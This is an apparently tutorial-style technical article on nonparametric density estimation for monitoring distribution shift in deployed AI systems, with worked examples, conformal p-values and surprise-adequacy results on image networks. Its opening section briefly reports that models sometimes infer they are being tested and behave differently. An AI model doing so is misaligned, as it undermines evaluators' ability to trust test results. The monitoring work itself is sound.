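# Detecting distribution shift in deployed AI outputs with nonparametric density estimates

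## What is compared, and how a density is estimated

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. Test results apply in use only to the extent that the two sets of data are similar, so operators want to know when they stop being similar. One way to check is to use the recorded test data to estimate a density, which describes where outputs were common and where they were rare, and then see where new outputs fall. The estimate is nonparametric if it doesn't assume a particular shape for the data.

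If a company tests a chat model on 10,000 prompts and then releases it to millions of people, the test prompts will rarely resemble what those people type. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Test suites can miss whole kinds of use, and evaluators often choose prompts because they are likely to provoke failures. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

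After the release, the company has many outputs but hardly any labels, meaning verdicts on whether an output was right. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", even for clinical prediction models, where a right answer exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists both missing ground truth and the detection of drift among the barriers. With so few labels, the company needs to know what it can learn from the outputs alone.

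The evaluated regime is the distribution of inputs, outputs and activations on which the company tested the model. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers for a given input. The company cannot observe a whole distribution, so it works with samples. The reference sample here is the recorded outputs for its 10,000 prompts, and the deployment sample is new outputs collected once the model is in use. The evaluated regime limits which conclusions the test results can support. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that an automated-driving safety record covers the roads, weather and traffic in which the cars collected it, and that any wider conclusion needs further evidence.

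### What can change, and what the outputs reveal

Write x for an input and o for the model's output. The distribution of outputs is then

$$p(o) = \int p(o \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

where p(x) describes what users send and p(o | x) describes how the model responds to it.

A covariate shift is a change in p(x) while the correct answer to each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. For the chat model, a covariate shift might happen in the week when schools reopen. Label shift is a change in the mix of correct answers, and it usually changes the inputs too. In flu season, for example, more patients have flu, though each flu patient looks much the same as before.

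When a model's inputs shift, its outputs usually shift too, but not always. If a model answers every medical question with the same advice to see a doctor, its text stays the same when the questions change from colds to chest pain. In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of shift detectors on images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note that such cases are possible with any mapping that sends many inputs to one value. They suspect that these cases are very unlikely unless an adversary constructs them, but they may be more likely in chat models that give stock refusals.

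The model itself can also change, which alters p(o | x). A company that rents a model through an API may not hear about it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention that providers might serve a cheaper, lower-precision copy. They also mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) reached users of Grok on X. They send the same prompt every time, the single letter "x", so that a systematic difference in the response can only come from the provider's side. In ordinary traffic the prompts vary, and changes can cancel out. For example, if a model says yes to half of its questions and no to the other half, an update that reverses every answer leaves the share of yes at 50%.

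Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of asking which team Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Suppose that users ask this as often as before and the model's weights stay the same. Neither factor under the integral depends on the correct answer, so the output distribution does not change, even though accuracy on this question drops to zero.

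No density estimate can find that, however good it is, and more data of the same kind does not help. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the general argument in another setting: if two accounts imply the same observations, no quantity of such observations can decide between them. The company needs labels, or news from outside. (Users may begin to correct the model, of course, and then the inputs have changed as well.)

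Conversely, outputs can shift without any harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) object to purely distributional tests for this reason in *When to Trust a PFN*, a paper on detecting harmful shift in models for tabular data. Dolin and colleagues separate the hypothesis that the distributions before and after deployment are equal from the hypothesis that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance τ. Testing the second hypothesis directly requires labels. A density of unlabelled outputs provides evidence only about the first.

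### One output or a whole batch

An item detector scores how unusual a single output is compared with the reference sample. A batch detector uses a two-sample test to check whether a group of outputs comes from the same distribution as the reference sample. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal, and analysts commonly reject it when a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

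Suppose the responses in the reference sample run from 50 to 500 words, and yesterday's 1,000 responses all had between 190 and 210. None of these lengths is unusual for a single response, but it is clearly unusual for all 1,000 to fall in such a narrow range. Conversely, one response in an unexpected script among 10,000 is clearly odd but barely changes a statistic computed over the whole batch. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which compares whole distributions and so cannot determine whether a given sample belongs to the old distribution or the new one.

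A monitor can test both individual decisions and batches of them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that does this for decisions made by language models. For each decision, the system measures how far the input lies from its nearest neighbours in a pool of familiar inputs. It also runs batch tests on the stream of decisions. One is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single variable. Another compares the histogram of predicted labels in a window of 50 items with the usual frequencies.

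A company can estimate the density of reference outputs and flag a single new output where that density is low. It can also compute the density at each output in a batch and test whether these values follow the same distribution as the values for reference outputs that it had set aside.

### What gets measured

Estimating a density requires converting the texts to numbers. The option that takes the least computation is a scalar score, such as the length of a response. Another such score is the average log-probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to a text's actual tokens measures how predictable the text was to the model.

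Perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability of a text falls, is a weak measure of how unfamiliar the text is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested it on a summarisation model and a translation model, and found that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar documents overlapped heavily. The summarisation model, trained on a news dataset called XSum, even gave articles from another news dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, lower perplexity than XSum articles. When two samples have similar perplexity scores, the densities estimated from those scores will also be similar.

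An embedding keeps more information by representing a text as a vector, often with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, such that similar texts lie close together. Activations are also vectors, taken from inside the model under study, and an embedding can be made from them. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the embedding is the average of the model's final-layer activations over the input tokens. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) directly compares the activations for a prompt with those for the response, on the idea that a hallucinated answer drifts away from its prompt. It counts how many prompt points have another prompt point as their nearest neighbour.

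### From five numbers to a density

Let the reference sample consist of five response lengths, in hundreds of words: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8.

A histogram divides the axis into bins and counts the points in each. With bins of width 2 that start at 0, the counts are 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1. Dividing each count by the number of points times the bin width, here 5 × 2 = 10, makes the total area equal to 1 and gives heights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. A new response of 750 words falls into the empty bin, so its estimated density is zero. If the bins start at 1 instead, the same response shares a bin with the 800-word one, and its estimated density is 0.1 even though the data haven't changed.

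A kernel density estimate (KDE) does away with the edges. It places a small smooth bump on every reference point and averages the bumps:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{K(u_1) + K(u_2) + \dots + K(u_n)}{n\,h}, \qquad u_i = (x - x_i)/h$$

Here n is the number of reference points, K is the shape of the bump and h is the bandwidth, which sets the bump's width. Each uᵢ is the distance from the reference point xᵢ to x, measured in bandwidths. Emanuel Parzen and Murray Rosenblatt developed the method independently. A common choice for K is the standard normal curve, whose height is 0.399 at its centre, 0.242 one unit away, 0.054 at two units, 0.004 at three and 0.0001 at four.

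With h = 1, the five points lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 5 units from x = 3, so their bumps contribute 0.054 + 0.242 + 0.399 + 0.242 + 0.000 = 0.937. Dividing by 5 gives a density of 0.187. At x = 6 the bumps total only 0.113, so the density is 0.023. The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth h, since a much smaller value would split the curve into separate spikes and a much larger one would merge it into a single mound.

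The parametric alternative is to assume a shape and estimate only its parameters. For a Gaussian these are the mean (3.6 here) and the standard deviation (2.70). How unusual a new point is then depends only on its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For vectors the corresponding quantity is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

where μ is the mean vector and Σ the covariance matrix, which accounts for coordinates that vary more than others or vary together. For the five lengths the methods give:

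| Length of new response | Histogram (bins from 0) | KDE, h = 1 | Fitted Gaussian | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0.2 | 0.187 | 0.144 | 0.22 |
| 600 words | 0 | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.89 |
| 800 words | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 1.63 |
| 1,200 words | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 3.11 |

In the table, the fitted Gaussian gives 600 words a higher density than 800 words, even though no reference response is close to 600 words long. The KDE gives 800 words the higher density. With only five reference responses, the gap around 600 words could easily be an accident of the sample. With 10,000 responses, some of them short replies and some long essays, the gap between the two groups would be real, and the Gaussian would still assign it high density.

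Text features form several groups, but the Mahalanobis distance assumes a single mode. *Rainproof* (2022), a study of detectors for text generators, calls this assumption the distance's main drawback. In classification, one can avoid the problem by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class, but free text has no such classes.

A KDE doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, so it needs more data than a parametric model with the right shape to reach the same accuracy. In one dimension, a hundred times as many reference points cut the mean squared error of a well-tuned KDE about 40-fold, compared with 100-fold for the parametric model.

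### Rating a detector

The false alarm rate is the share of unshifted items or batches that a detector flags. If the company sets aside 1,000 reference outputs, computes their densities and sets the threshold so that 50 of them fall below it, the false alarm rate is 5%. These outputs must be separate from the ones used to build the estimate, because an output's own bump raises the density at that point. In the five-number example, the density at 800 words is 0.080, and nearly all of it comes from the bump centered there. Without that bump, the density would be 0.00003, about the same as at 1,200 words.

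*SHIFT-JEV* sets its alarms so that at most 5% of whole streams without a shift raise one, which is far stricter than allowing false alarms on 5% of single items. For batches, Nguyen and colleagues study a rule in which the analyst scores K batches from the evaluated regime and flags a new batch if its score falls in the lowest fraction α of theirs. They prove that the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), provided that the new batch is exchangeable with the old ones when nothing has shifted and that the analyst fixed all settings beforehand. With 99 batches and α = 5%, the bound is 6%.

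Power is the probability that a test flags a shift that is present. If the company simulates 100 shifted batches and the test flags 80, the estimated power is 0.8. This estimate is hard to interpret without the batch size and the contamination fraction, which is the share of outputs that come from the new distribution. Rabanser and colleagues therefore varied both, using batches of 10 to 10,000 images and shifting 10% to 100% of the images.

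The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector separates shifted from unshifted items, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random shifted item above a random unshifted one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two shifted outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unshifted ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the shifted output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The same calculation works for batches of outputs. Chauvin and colleagues compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered version 1,000 times, then computed the AUROC from the two sets of scores.

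For an item detector, which judges each output separately, none of these figures depends on how rare shifted outputs are, but the company's workload does. Suppose a detector flags 90% of shifted outputs and 5% of the others, and one output in 10,000 is shifted. Among a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 shifted ones and about 50,000 of the others.

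## One output score: bandwidth and the tail of the estimate

Suppose the company gives each output a single score, such as its average log-probability, and the scores in the evaluated regime follow a standard normal distribution. Real scores would not follow it exactly, but the assumption lets us compare every estimate with the true density. The reference sample holds 10,000 scores, and the largest is 3.85, which is typical for a sample of this size. After release, an output scores 5. About 3 unshifted scores in 10 million are higher, and the true density at 5 is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which we can compare with the KDE's estimate.

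### Where the bandwidth comes from

A KDE differs from the true density f because it blurs f by averaging over a neighbourhood, which causes bias, and because it uses a finite number of points, which causes noise. Zambom and Dias (2012), in *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics*, derive both errors from the formula for the estimate.

To find the bias, average the estimate at x over all the samples that the company could have drawn:

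$$E\,\hat f(x) = \int K(y)\, f(x - hy)\, dy \approx f(x) + \frac{h^2}{2} f''(x)$$

The approximation comes from expanding f around x. The term in h drops out because the bump is symmetric, and the term in h² has this simple form because a standard normal bump has variance 1. Near a peak the density curves downwards, so f″ is negative and the estimate is too low on average. In the tails the density curves upwards, so the estimate is too high on average.

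The noise follows from the fact that the estimate is an average of n independent terms. Its variance is about

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x) \approx \frac{R(K)\, f(x)}{nh}$$

where R(K) is the integral of K², or 0.282 for the normal bump. A narrow bump reaches few reference points, so a small h means little bias and a lot of noise. Adding the variance to the squared bias and integrating over all x gives the mean integrated squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy:

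$$\mathrm{MISE} \approx \frac{R(K)}{nh} + \frac{h^4}{4} R(f'')$$

Here R(f″) is the integral of the squared second derivative, which is large for a density with sharp features. The first term needs hardly any assumptions. According to *Weak-Curvature AMISE and Plug-in Bandwidth Selection for Kernel Density Estimation* (2026), the integrated variance never exceeds R(K)/(nh), even if f is not smooth. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best bandwidth:

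$$h = \left(\frac{R(K)}{n\,R(f'')}\right)^{1/5}$$

This requires R(f″), which depends on the unknown density. The simplest solution is to use its value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 0.212/σ⁵. Replacing σ with the sample's standard deviation s gives h = 1.06 s n^(−1/5). For 10,000 scores, n^(−1/5) is 0.158, so h is about 0.168s.

At this bandwidth the variance makes up four fifths of the overall error. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/5), which explains the 40-fold improvement from a hundred times as much data. (With d coordinates instead of one, the exponent is only −4/(d + 4).)

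A few outliers can make the rule's bandwidth too large. If ten of the 10,000 scores were logging errors with a value of 100, s would rise from 1 to 3.3 and h from 0.168 to 0.56. *Density Estimation* (Sheather, 2004) describes a common variant that lowers the factor to 0.9 and replaces s with the interquartile range divided by 1.34 whenever that is smaller. This variant gives an h of about 0.14 with or without the ten errors. If the scores form two groups, though, both measures of spread mostly reflect the distance between the groups, and either version of the rule can make h large enough to blur them into one.

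### Noise from the centre to the tail

Dividing the standard deviation of the estimate by f gives the relative error due to noise:

$$\text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.282}{n h f(x)}}$$

With n = 10,000 and h = 0.168, the noise grows quickly away from the centre:

| Score | True density | Expected reference scores within one bandwidth | Relative error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1,330 | 2% |
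| 2 | 0.054 | 180 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 15 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.5 | about 110% |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.006 | over 1,000% |

A density can't be negative, so an error of 110% can't be symmetric. At a score of 4, most samples have no score nearby, so their estimate is too low, while a few have one or two and their estimate is much too high. The imbalance is greater at 5, where the estimate is 39% too high on average over all possible samples but far too low in almost every one. That average comes almost entirely from the rare samples that contain a score close to 5.

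The bandwidth of 0.168 does not prevent this, because the MISE adds up squared errors in the density itself. Where the density is tiny, even a large relative error adds little to the total. Scores more than three standard deviations from the mean together contribute about 0.3% of the MISE, so minimising it mainly means fitting the middle of the distribution.

One could instead choose the bandwidth that minimises the error at a single point. For a score of 4, the same formulas give a bandwidth of about 0.25, which reduces the total relative error at that point, including bias, from about 114% to 103%. The improvement is small because there is so little data near 4.

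### Beyond the largest score

The bump nearest to 5 is the one on the largest reference score, 3.85. It lies 1.15 away, which is 6.85 bandwidths, and its contribution is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000 \times 0.168} \times 0.399 \times e^{-6.85^2/2} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-14}$$

The other bumps lie further away and add almost nothing. The true density is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 90 million. Doubling the bandwidth to 0.336 puts the nearest bump 3.42 bandwidths away and raises its contribution by a factor of about 20 million, to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷.

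The bump's shape matters as much as its width. Zambom and Dias note that the Epanechnikov kernel, an arch that reaches zero at a finite distance, has the lowest MISE of all kernels that are themselves densities. Its best bandwidth here is 0.372, so the estimate is exactly zero above 4.22. A Cauchy kernel's height falls only as the inverse square of the distance, so all 10,000 bumps add to the estimate at 5 and make it more than a thousand times too high.

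| Kernel and bandwidth | Estimated density at 5 |
|---|---|
| Normal, 0.084 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Normal, 0.168 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Normal, 0.336 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Epanechnikov, 0.372 | 0 |
| Cauchy, 0.168 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| True density | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

(The rows for the normal kernel count only the nearest bump.) The 10,000 scores are the same in every row. For the normal kernel, the data affect the estimate at 5 almost entirely through the largest score, which is partly luck. About one sample in eight has a largest score above 4.2. If the largest score were 4.2 instead of 3.85, the estimate at 5 for h = 0.168 would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, almost 180,000 times higher. The value in the tail therefore reflects the kernel and a single reference point, and doesn't measure how rare a score of 5 is.

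### Remedies and what they cost

Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, illustrates the problem with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which ranged from 1 to 737 days. With a bandwidth of 20 days, the right-hand tail of the estimate is noisy. A bandwidth of 60 days still leaves a slight bump in the tail, even though it already makes the main part of the distribution look too wide.

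One remedy is to use wider bumps where the data are sparser. In the variable kernel method that Silverman describes, each bump's width is proportional to the distance from its reference point to the k-th nearest other point. With k = 8, the noise in the tail of the treatment data disappears. The analyst must now choose both k and the overall scale. *Kernel density estimation via diffusion* (2010) points out that many related methods also require a preliminary density estimate to set the widths. Such an estimate is least reliable in the tail.

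The company also can't learn how fast the density falls beyond the data by widening the bump. If the bump on 3.85 were ten times as wide as before, it would contribute 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 5, about 13 times the true density. A width of about 0.4 would give nearly the right value, but the company would need to know the true density already to choose that width.

Another remedy is to transform the scores so that the extreme ones lie closer together, estimate the density on the new scale and convert it back. Béranger, Duong and colleagues do this in *Exploratory data analysis for moderate extreme values using non-parametric kernel methods* (2016) by taking the logarithm of each value's distance from a point slightly below the minimum. They simulated 400 samples of 2,000 points from each of three skewed distributions and compared the estimates above the 95% quantile with the true density. The transformed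 estimates were consistently more accurate than ordinary KDEs, and the choice of bandwidth rule mattered much less than the transformation.

Even so, the transformed estimates had lighter tails than the true densities. Béranger and colleagues suggest that the normal kernel may be responsible, since its light tail stays light after the transformation. They aim only to estimate the density around and slightly beyond the observed range.

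A transformation has to suit the data. If the smallest of the 10,000 normal scores were −3.85, this recipe would place the starting point at about −4.24. The bumps would become about twice as wide near the largest score, much as if the company had doubled h, and about ten times narrower near the smallest. A new score of −5 would have no logarithm because it lies below the starting point. Silverman shows a related side effect in the treatment data, where converting back from logarithms produces a large spike near zero days.

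Kernels with heavier tails can help when the data have heavy tails. *Gamma-weibull kernel estimation of the heavy tailed densities* (2016) uses one kernel close to zero and a heavier-tailed one further out, so the analyst has to choose two bandwidths and a changeover point. *Nonparametric, data-based kernel interpolation for particle-tracking simulations and kernel density estimation* (2020) derives the kernel's shape from the data through repeated estimation. On samples of 1,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, this kernel tended to extend past the extreme values better than a normal kernel did. In 2 of the 100 samples, values around 50,000 kept the procedure from converging within 100 rounds.

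Cross-validation avoids the 1.06 rule's assumption that the density is roughly normal. The usual version estimates the density at each reference score from the others, and uses these values to find the bandwidth with the smallest integrated squared error. It works for many kinds of density but is erratic. Sheather applied it to 500 points from a standard normal distribution, for which the best bandwidth is 0.315. Cross-validation chose 0.059, and the resulting curve had many false peaks.

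The relative error of the chosen bandwidth shrinks only as n^(−1/10), so going from 500 scores to 10,000 would reduce it by about a quarter. A plug-in rule, which estimates R(f″) from the data with a separate bandwidth, gave a bandwidth of 0.277 for the same 500 points. This rule converges faster but assumes a smoother density. Both methods are designed to minimize the overall error, to which the tail contributes almost nothing.

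A version that maximises the likelihood of the left-out scores does respond to the tail, perhaps too strongly. With h = 0.168, a single stray reference score of 8 would have a log-density of about −313, compared with an average of about −1.4 for the others. That one score would roughly double the bandwidth chosen for the whole sample.

### A detector needs only a ranking

If the company only wants to flag the output, it just needs to know that the density at 5 is lower than at almost all reference scores. Every normal-kernel estimate in the table is low enough for that, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 90 million and still rank the output correctly.

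The ranking can differ for equally rare new scores, such as −4.1 and 4.1. If the smallest reference score were −3.6 and the largest were still 3.85, the estimated density at −4.1 would be more than 20 times lower than at 4.1. But both scores would rank near the bottom, so this error would rarely change a decision.

As before, the company sets the threshold with reference scores that it kept out of the estimate, here another 10,000. It counts how many of them have an estimated density as low as that of the new score x. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the resulting p-value:

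$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \hat f(s_i) \le \hat f(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Here s₁, …, sₙ are the held-out scores. If nothing has shifted, the new score is exchangeable with them, meaning every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score's density is then equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most α. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the company flags an output if its density is lower than the 100th lowest held-out density. In the normal example, it flags scores beyond about ±2.58.

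The method is an example of conformal inference, which uses ranks among held-out data to give guarantees without assuming a distribution. The guarantee holds for any detector that produces the scores, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the density estimate. The company could double the bandwidth, recompute the held-out densities and still have a false alarm rate of 1%. But the guarantee doesn't show that the detector is good at catching shifted outputs. A detector that gave every output a random score would have the same false alarm rate and would catch only 1% of shifted outputs.

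The guarantee holds only on average over all the held-out sets the company could have drawn, and the company has only one. With a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate lies between about 0.8% and 1.2% for 19 in 20 sets. If the company flags only outputs with a lower density than all 10,000 held-out scores, the average rate is 1 in 10,001, but for about one set in seven the actual rate is more than twice that. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, and report that this stronger guarantee sometimes reduces power.

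Because every p-value uses the same held-out scores, the p-values for different outputs are also slightly correlated. The correlation is about 1/n, but its effect grows with the size of the batch. Fisher's test, which combines many p-values into one by adding their logarithms, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that for a batch three times as large as the held-out set, the test's nominal 5% false alarm rate becomes 20.5%. They also give a corrected threshold.

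Exchangeability can also fail. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in the held-out set make the p-values too large. If 100 of the 10,000 held-out outputs were unnoticed failures, each with a lower density than the new output, the new output's p-value would be at least 101/10,001, or about 1%. The opposite error, a p-value that is too small, occurs when ordinary inputs change in quality. In tests on images of industrial products, *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) found that noise and JPEG compression raised the anomaly scores of normal images, and the false alarm rate rose above the nominal level.

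### Why no p-value is below 1/10,001

In all but about one in 170 held-out sets, a score of 5 has a lower density than every held-out score. The count in the formula is then zero, and the p-value is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. A score of 50 gets the same p-value. The true probability of a score at least as far from zero as 5 is about 6 in 10 million, but 10,000 held-out scores are too few to distinguish that from 1 in 10,000.

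Dropping the "+1" from the formula wouldn't help, because the p-value would become zero, which would imply that an unshifted output could never have such a score. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) points out that the extra 1 prevents this and also makes the guarantee exact for a finite sample. With only eight held-out scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, so a detector with a 5% threshold never raises an alarm.

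With 10,000 held-out scores, the limit matters when the company tests many outputs at once. Suppose the 100 shifted outputs in the earlier example of a million all have a score of 50. About 100 of the unshifted outputs will also have a lower density than every held-out score. These roughly 200 outputs all get the p-value 1/10,001, so no threshold can separate the shifted ones from the unshifted ones.

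The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to choose a threshold for many tests. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. Bates and colleagues prove that it does so with conformal p-values, again on average over held-out sets. To flag r outputs out of m at the 5% level, the procedure requires the r-th smallest p-value to be at most 0.05 × r/m. For a million outputs and a smallest possible p-value of 1/10,001, r must be at least 2,000. The company has only about 200 outputs at that minimum p-value, so it will usually flag nothing.

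*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) addresses this problem when the held-out scores have unequal weights. The weights correct for a known change in the inputs, but they raise the minimum p-value further because a few held-out scores end up with most of the weight. One established solution is to give an output beyond all the held-out scores a random p-value, drawn uniformly between zero and the minimum. An extreme output can then go undetected if the draw is too high.

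Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a KDE to the held-out scores and use the area under its tail as the p-value. This p-value has no minimum and needs no random draw. In their experiments, the method detected anomalies where the rank-based method found none, and error rates stayed under control. They state that these p-values are not conformal and have no guarantee for finite samples. They prove a guarantee only as the sample size goes to infinity.

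In the normal example, the area depends on the bandwidth, like the density. If the largest held-out score is again 3.85, the estimated area above 5 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ with h = 0.168 and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with h = 0.336, while the true probability is 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the company uses the smaller bandwidth and flags outputs with an estimated area below one in a million, it will flag every score above about 4.24, including about 11 in every million unshifted scores. To get a reliable p-value of one in a million, the company needs at least 999,999 held-out scores or an assumption about the shape of the tail, such as one from extreme value theory.

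## Kernel density estimates on the activations of vision networks

A single score such as the average log-probability discards most of what a network computes about an input. The activations of one layer retain much more, but they form a vector with dozens or hundreds of coordinates. Image classifiers are convenient for estimating the density of such vectors because the test images are labeled and researchers can easily create a shift by altering the images or taking them from another dataset.

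### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) measures how unfamiliar an input is to a network, to help choose test inputs. It argues that a good test set should include both inputs similar to the training data and very different ones. The measure builds on a 2017 method by Feinman and colleagues, which used a KDE to detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

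The tester first chooses a layer and records its activations for every training image. The training data therefore serve as the reference sample. The next step is to drop neurons whose activations barely vary (a variance below 10⁻⁵), since they add little information. The tester then fits a KDE with normal bumps to the remaining activations, separately for each class that the network can predict. The score of a new image x is

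$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f_c(a(x))$$

where a(x) is the image's activation vector and f̂_c is the estimate for the predicted class c. LSA stands for likelihood-based surprise adequacy, and it is high where training activations were rare. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the image gets a high score if its activations are unusual for a 1, even if they are common among 7s.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a distance-based score. It takes the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the predicted class and divides it by the distance from that training image to the nearest one of another class.

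The researchers tested both scores on two networks, one that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) with 99.3% accuracy and one that classifies ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) with 82.3% accuracy. Even among unaltered test images, the networks made more mistakes on those with higher scores. The researchers created 10,000 adversarial examples with each of five attacks. They trained a simple classifier on the scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images and tested it on the other 9,000 of each.

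On MNIST, the KDE score from the first layer had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every attack. With the last hidden layer, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.94 for four attacks and only 0.38 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is worse than guessing. Many of those altered images had a higher estimated density than the originals. CIFAR-10 was harder:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | KDE, best layer | KDE, deepest layer | Distance, best layer |
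|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Basic iterative, version A | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Basic iterative, version B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Jacobian saliency map | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The best layer for the KDE differed from attack to attack. A KDE on one late layer detected version B of the iterative attack almost perfectly but version A hardly better than chance. An operator who doesn't know what the next shift will look like can't choose the best layer in advance, so the results in the "best layer" columns are optimistic.

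The paper's introduction highlights an AUROC of 0.945 on CIFAR-10 and a 77.5% improvement from retraining on images with a wide range of scores, but both figures are for the distance score, not the KDE. The 77.5% is a relative gain, from 15.6% to 27.7% accuracy on one attack.

### Retraining, running time and crashes

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 MNIST networks with the same design and repeated the detection experiment on each. For fast gradient sign examples, the average AUROC was 0.92 with the KDE and 0.97 with the distance score. They also tested corruptions closer to what a deployed camera might encounter, such as a change in contrast, and the averages fell to 0.78 and 0.84, respectively.

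The KDE's AUROC on adversarial examples ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the 100 networks, which differed only in the randomness of training. The distance score varied less than a third as much. A company that retrains its model with identical settings would therefore have to test the monitor again. The bandwidth affected the average AUROC and how much it varied. The standard rules of thumb for choosing the bandwidth worked well in this case.

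The running time depends heavily on the code. A KDE compares each new image with all the reference images, and the distance score also searches through them. With the original code, scoring 10,000 images on a laptop took 10 seconds with the KDE and almost five minutes with the distance score. Weiss and colleagues cut these times to 4 and 13 seconds, not counting the time to fit the KDE. They also found that a KDE fitted on half the training data had nearly the same AUROC.

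More seriously, the KDE can crash. The usual software gives every bump the same shape as the covariance matrix of the reference data, which it has to invert. The inversion fails if some neurons are exact combinations of others, and rounding errors can make it fail if they are almost exact combinations. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, avoided most crashes by keeping only the neurons with the highest variance and adding a small number to the matrix's diagonal. If the calculation still fails, their code returns a surprise of 0, so a live monitor would probably treat the input as familiar.

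Their study compared many scores on three image datasets and one set of film reviews, with 100 trained networks for each. The aim was to find misclassified inputs early when working through a test set from the highest score to the lowest. The measure is the average percentage of faults detected, which is about 50% for a random order. These are the results for test sets that mix ordinary and corrupted inputs:

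| Dataset | KDE | One Gaussian per class | Distance score | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 64.3% | 64.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| IMDb reviews | 56.1% | 64.1% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

The last column ranks inputs by the probability the network assigns to its own prediction, starting with the lowest. This ranking takes about a second for an MNIST test set, compared with 152 seconds for the KDE and 1,060 seconds for the distance score. On ordinary inputs alone, the KDE again came last of the four methods on every dataset.

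Finding errors is a different task from detecting shift. If the network classifies a corrupted image correctly, a high score for that image counts against the detector here, though it would be right for a shift monitor. Still, the KDE and the Gaussian were tested on the same task, and the KDE never did better, even though it can fit a distribution of any shape. The number of coordinates is a likely reason.

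### The effect of dimension

In one dimension, the number of reference points that contribute to the estimate at a given location is roughly proportional to nh. With d coordinates, a bump of width h covers a volume proportional to h^d, so the number is proportional to nh^d. The variance grows accordingly, while the bias still depends on h²:

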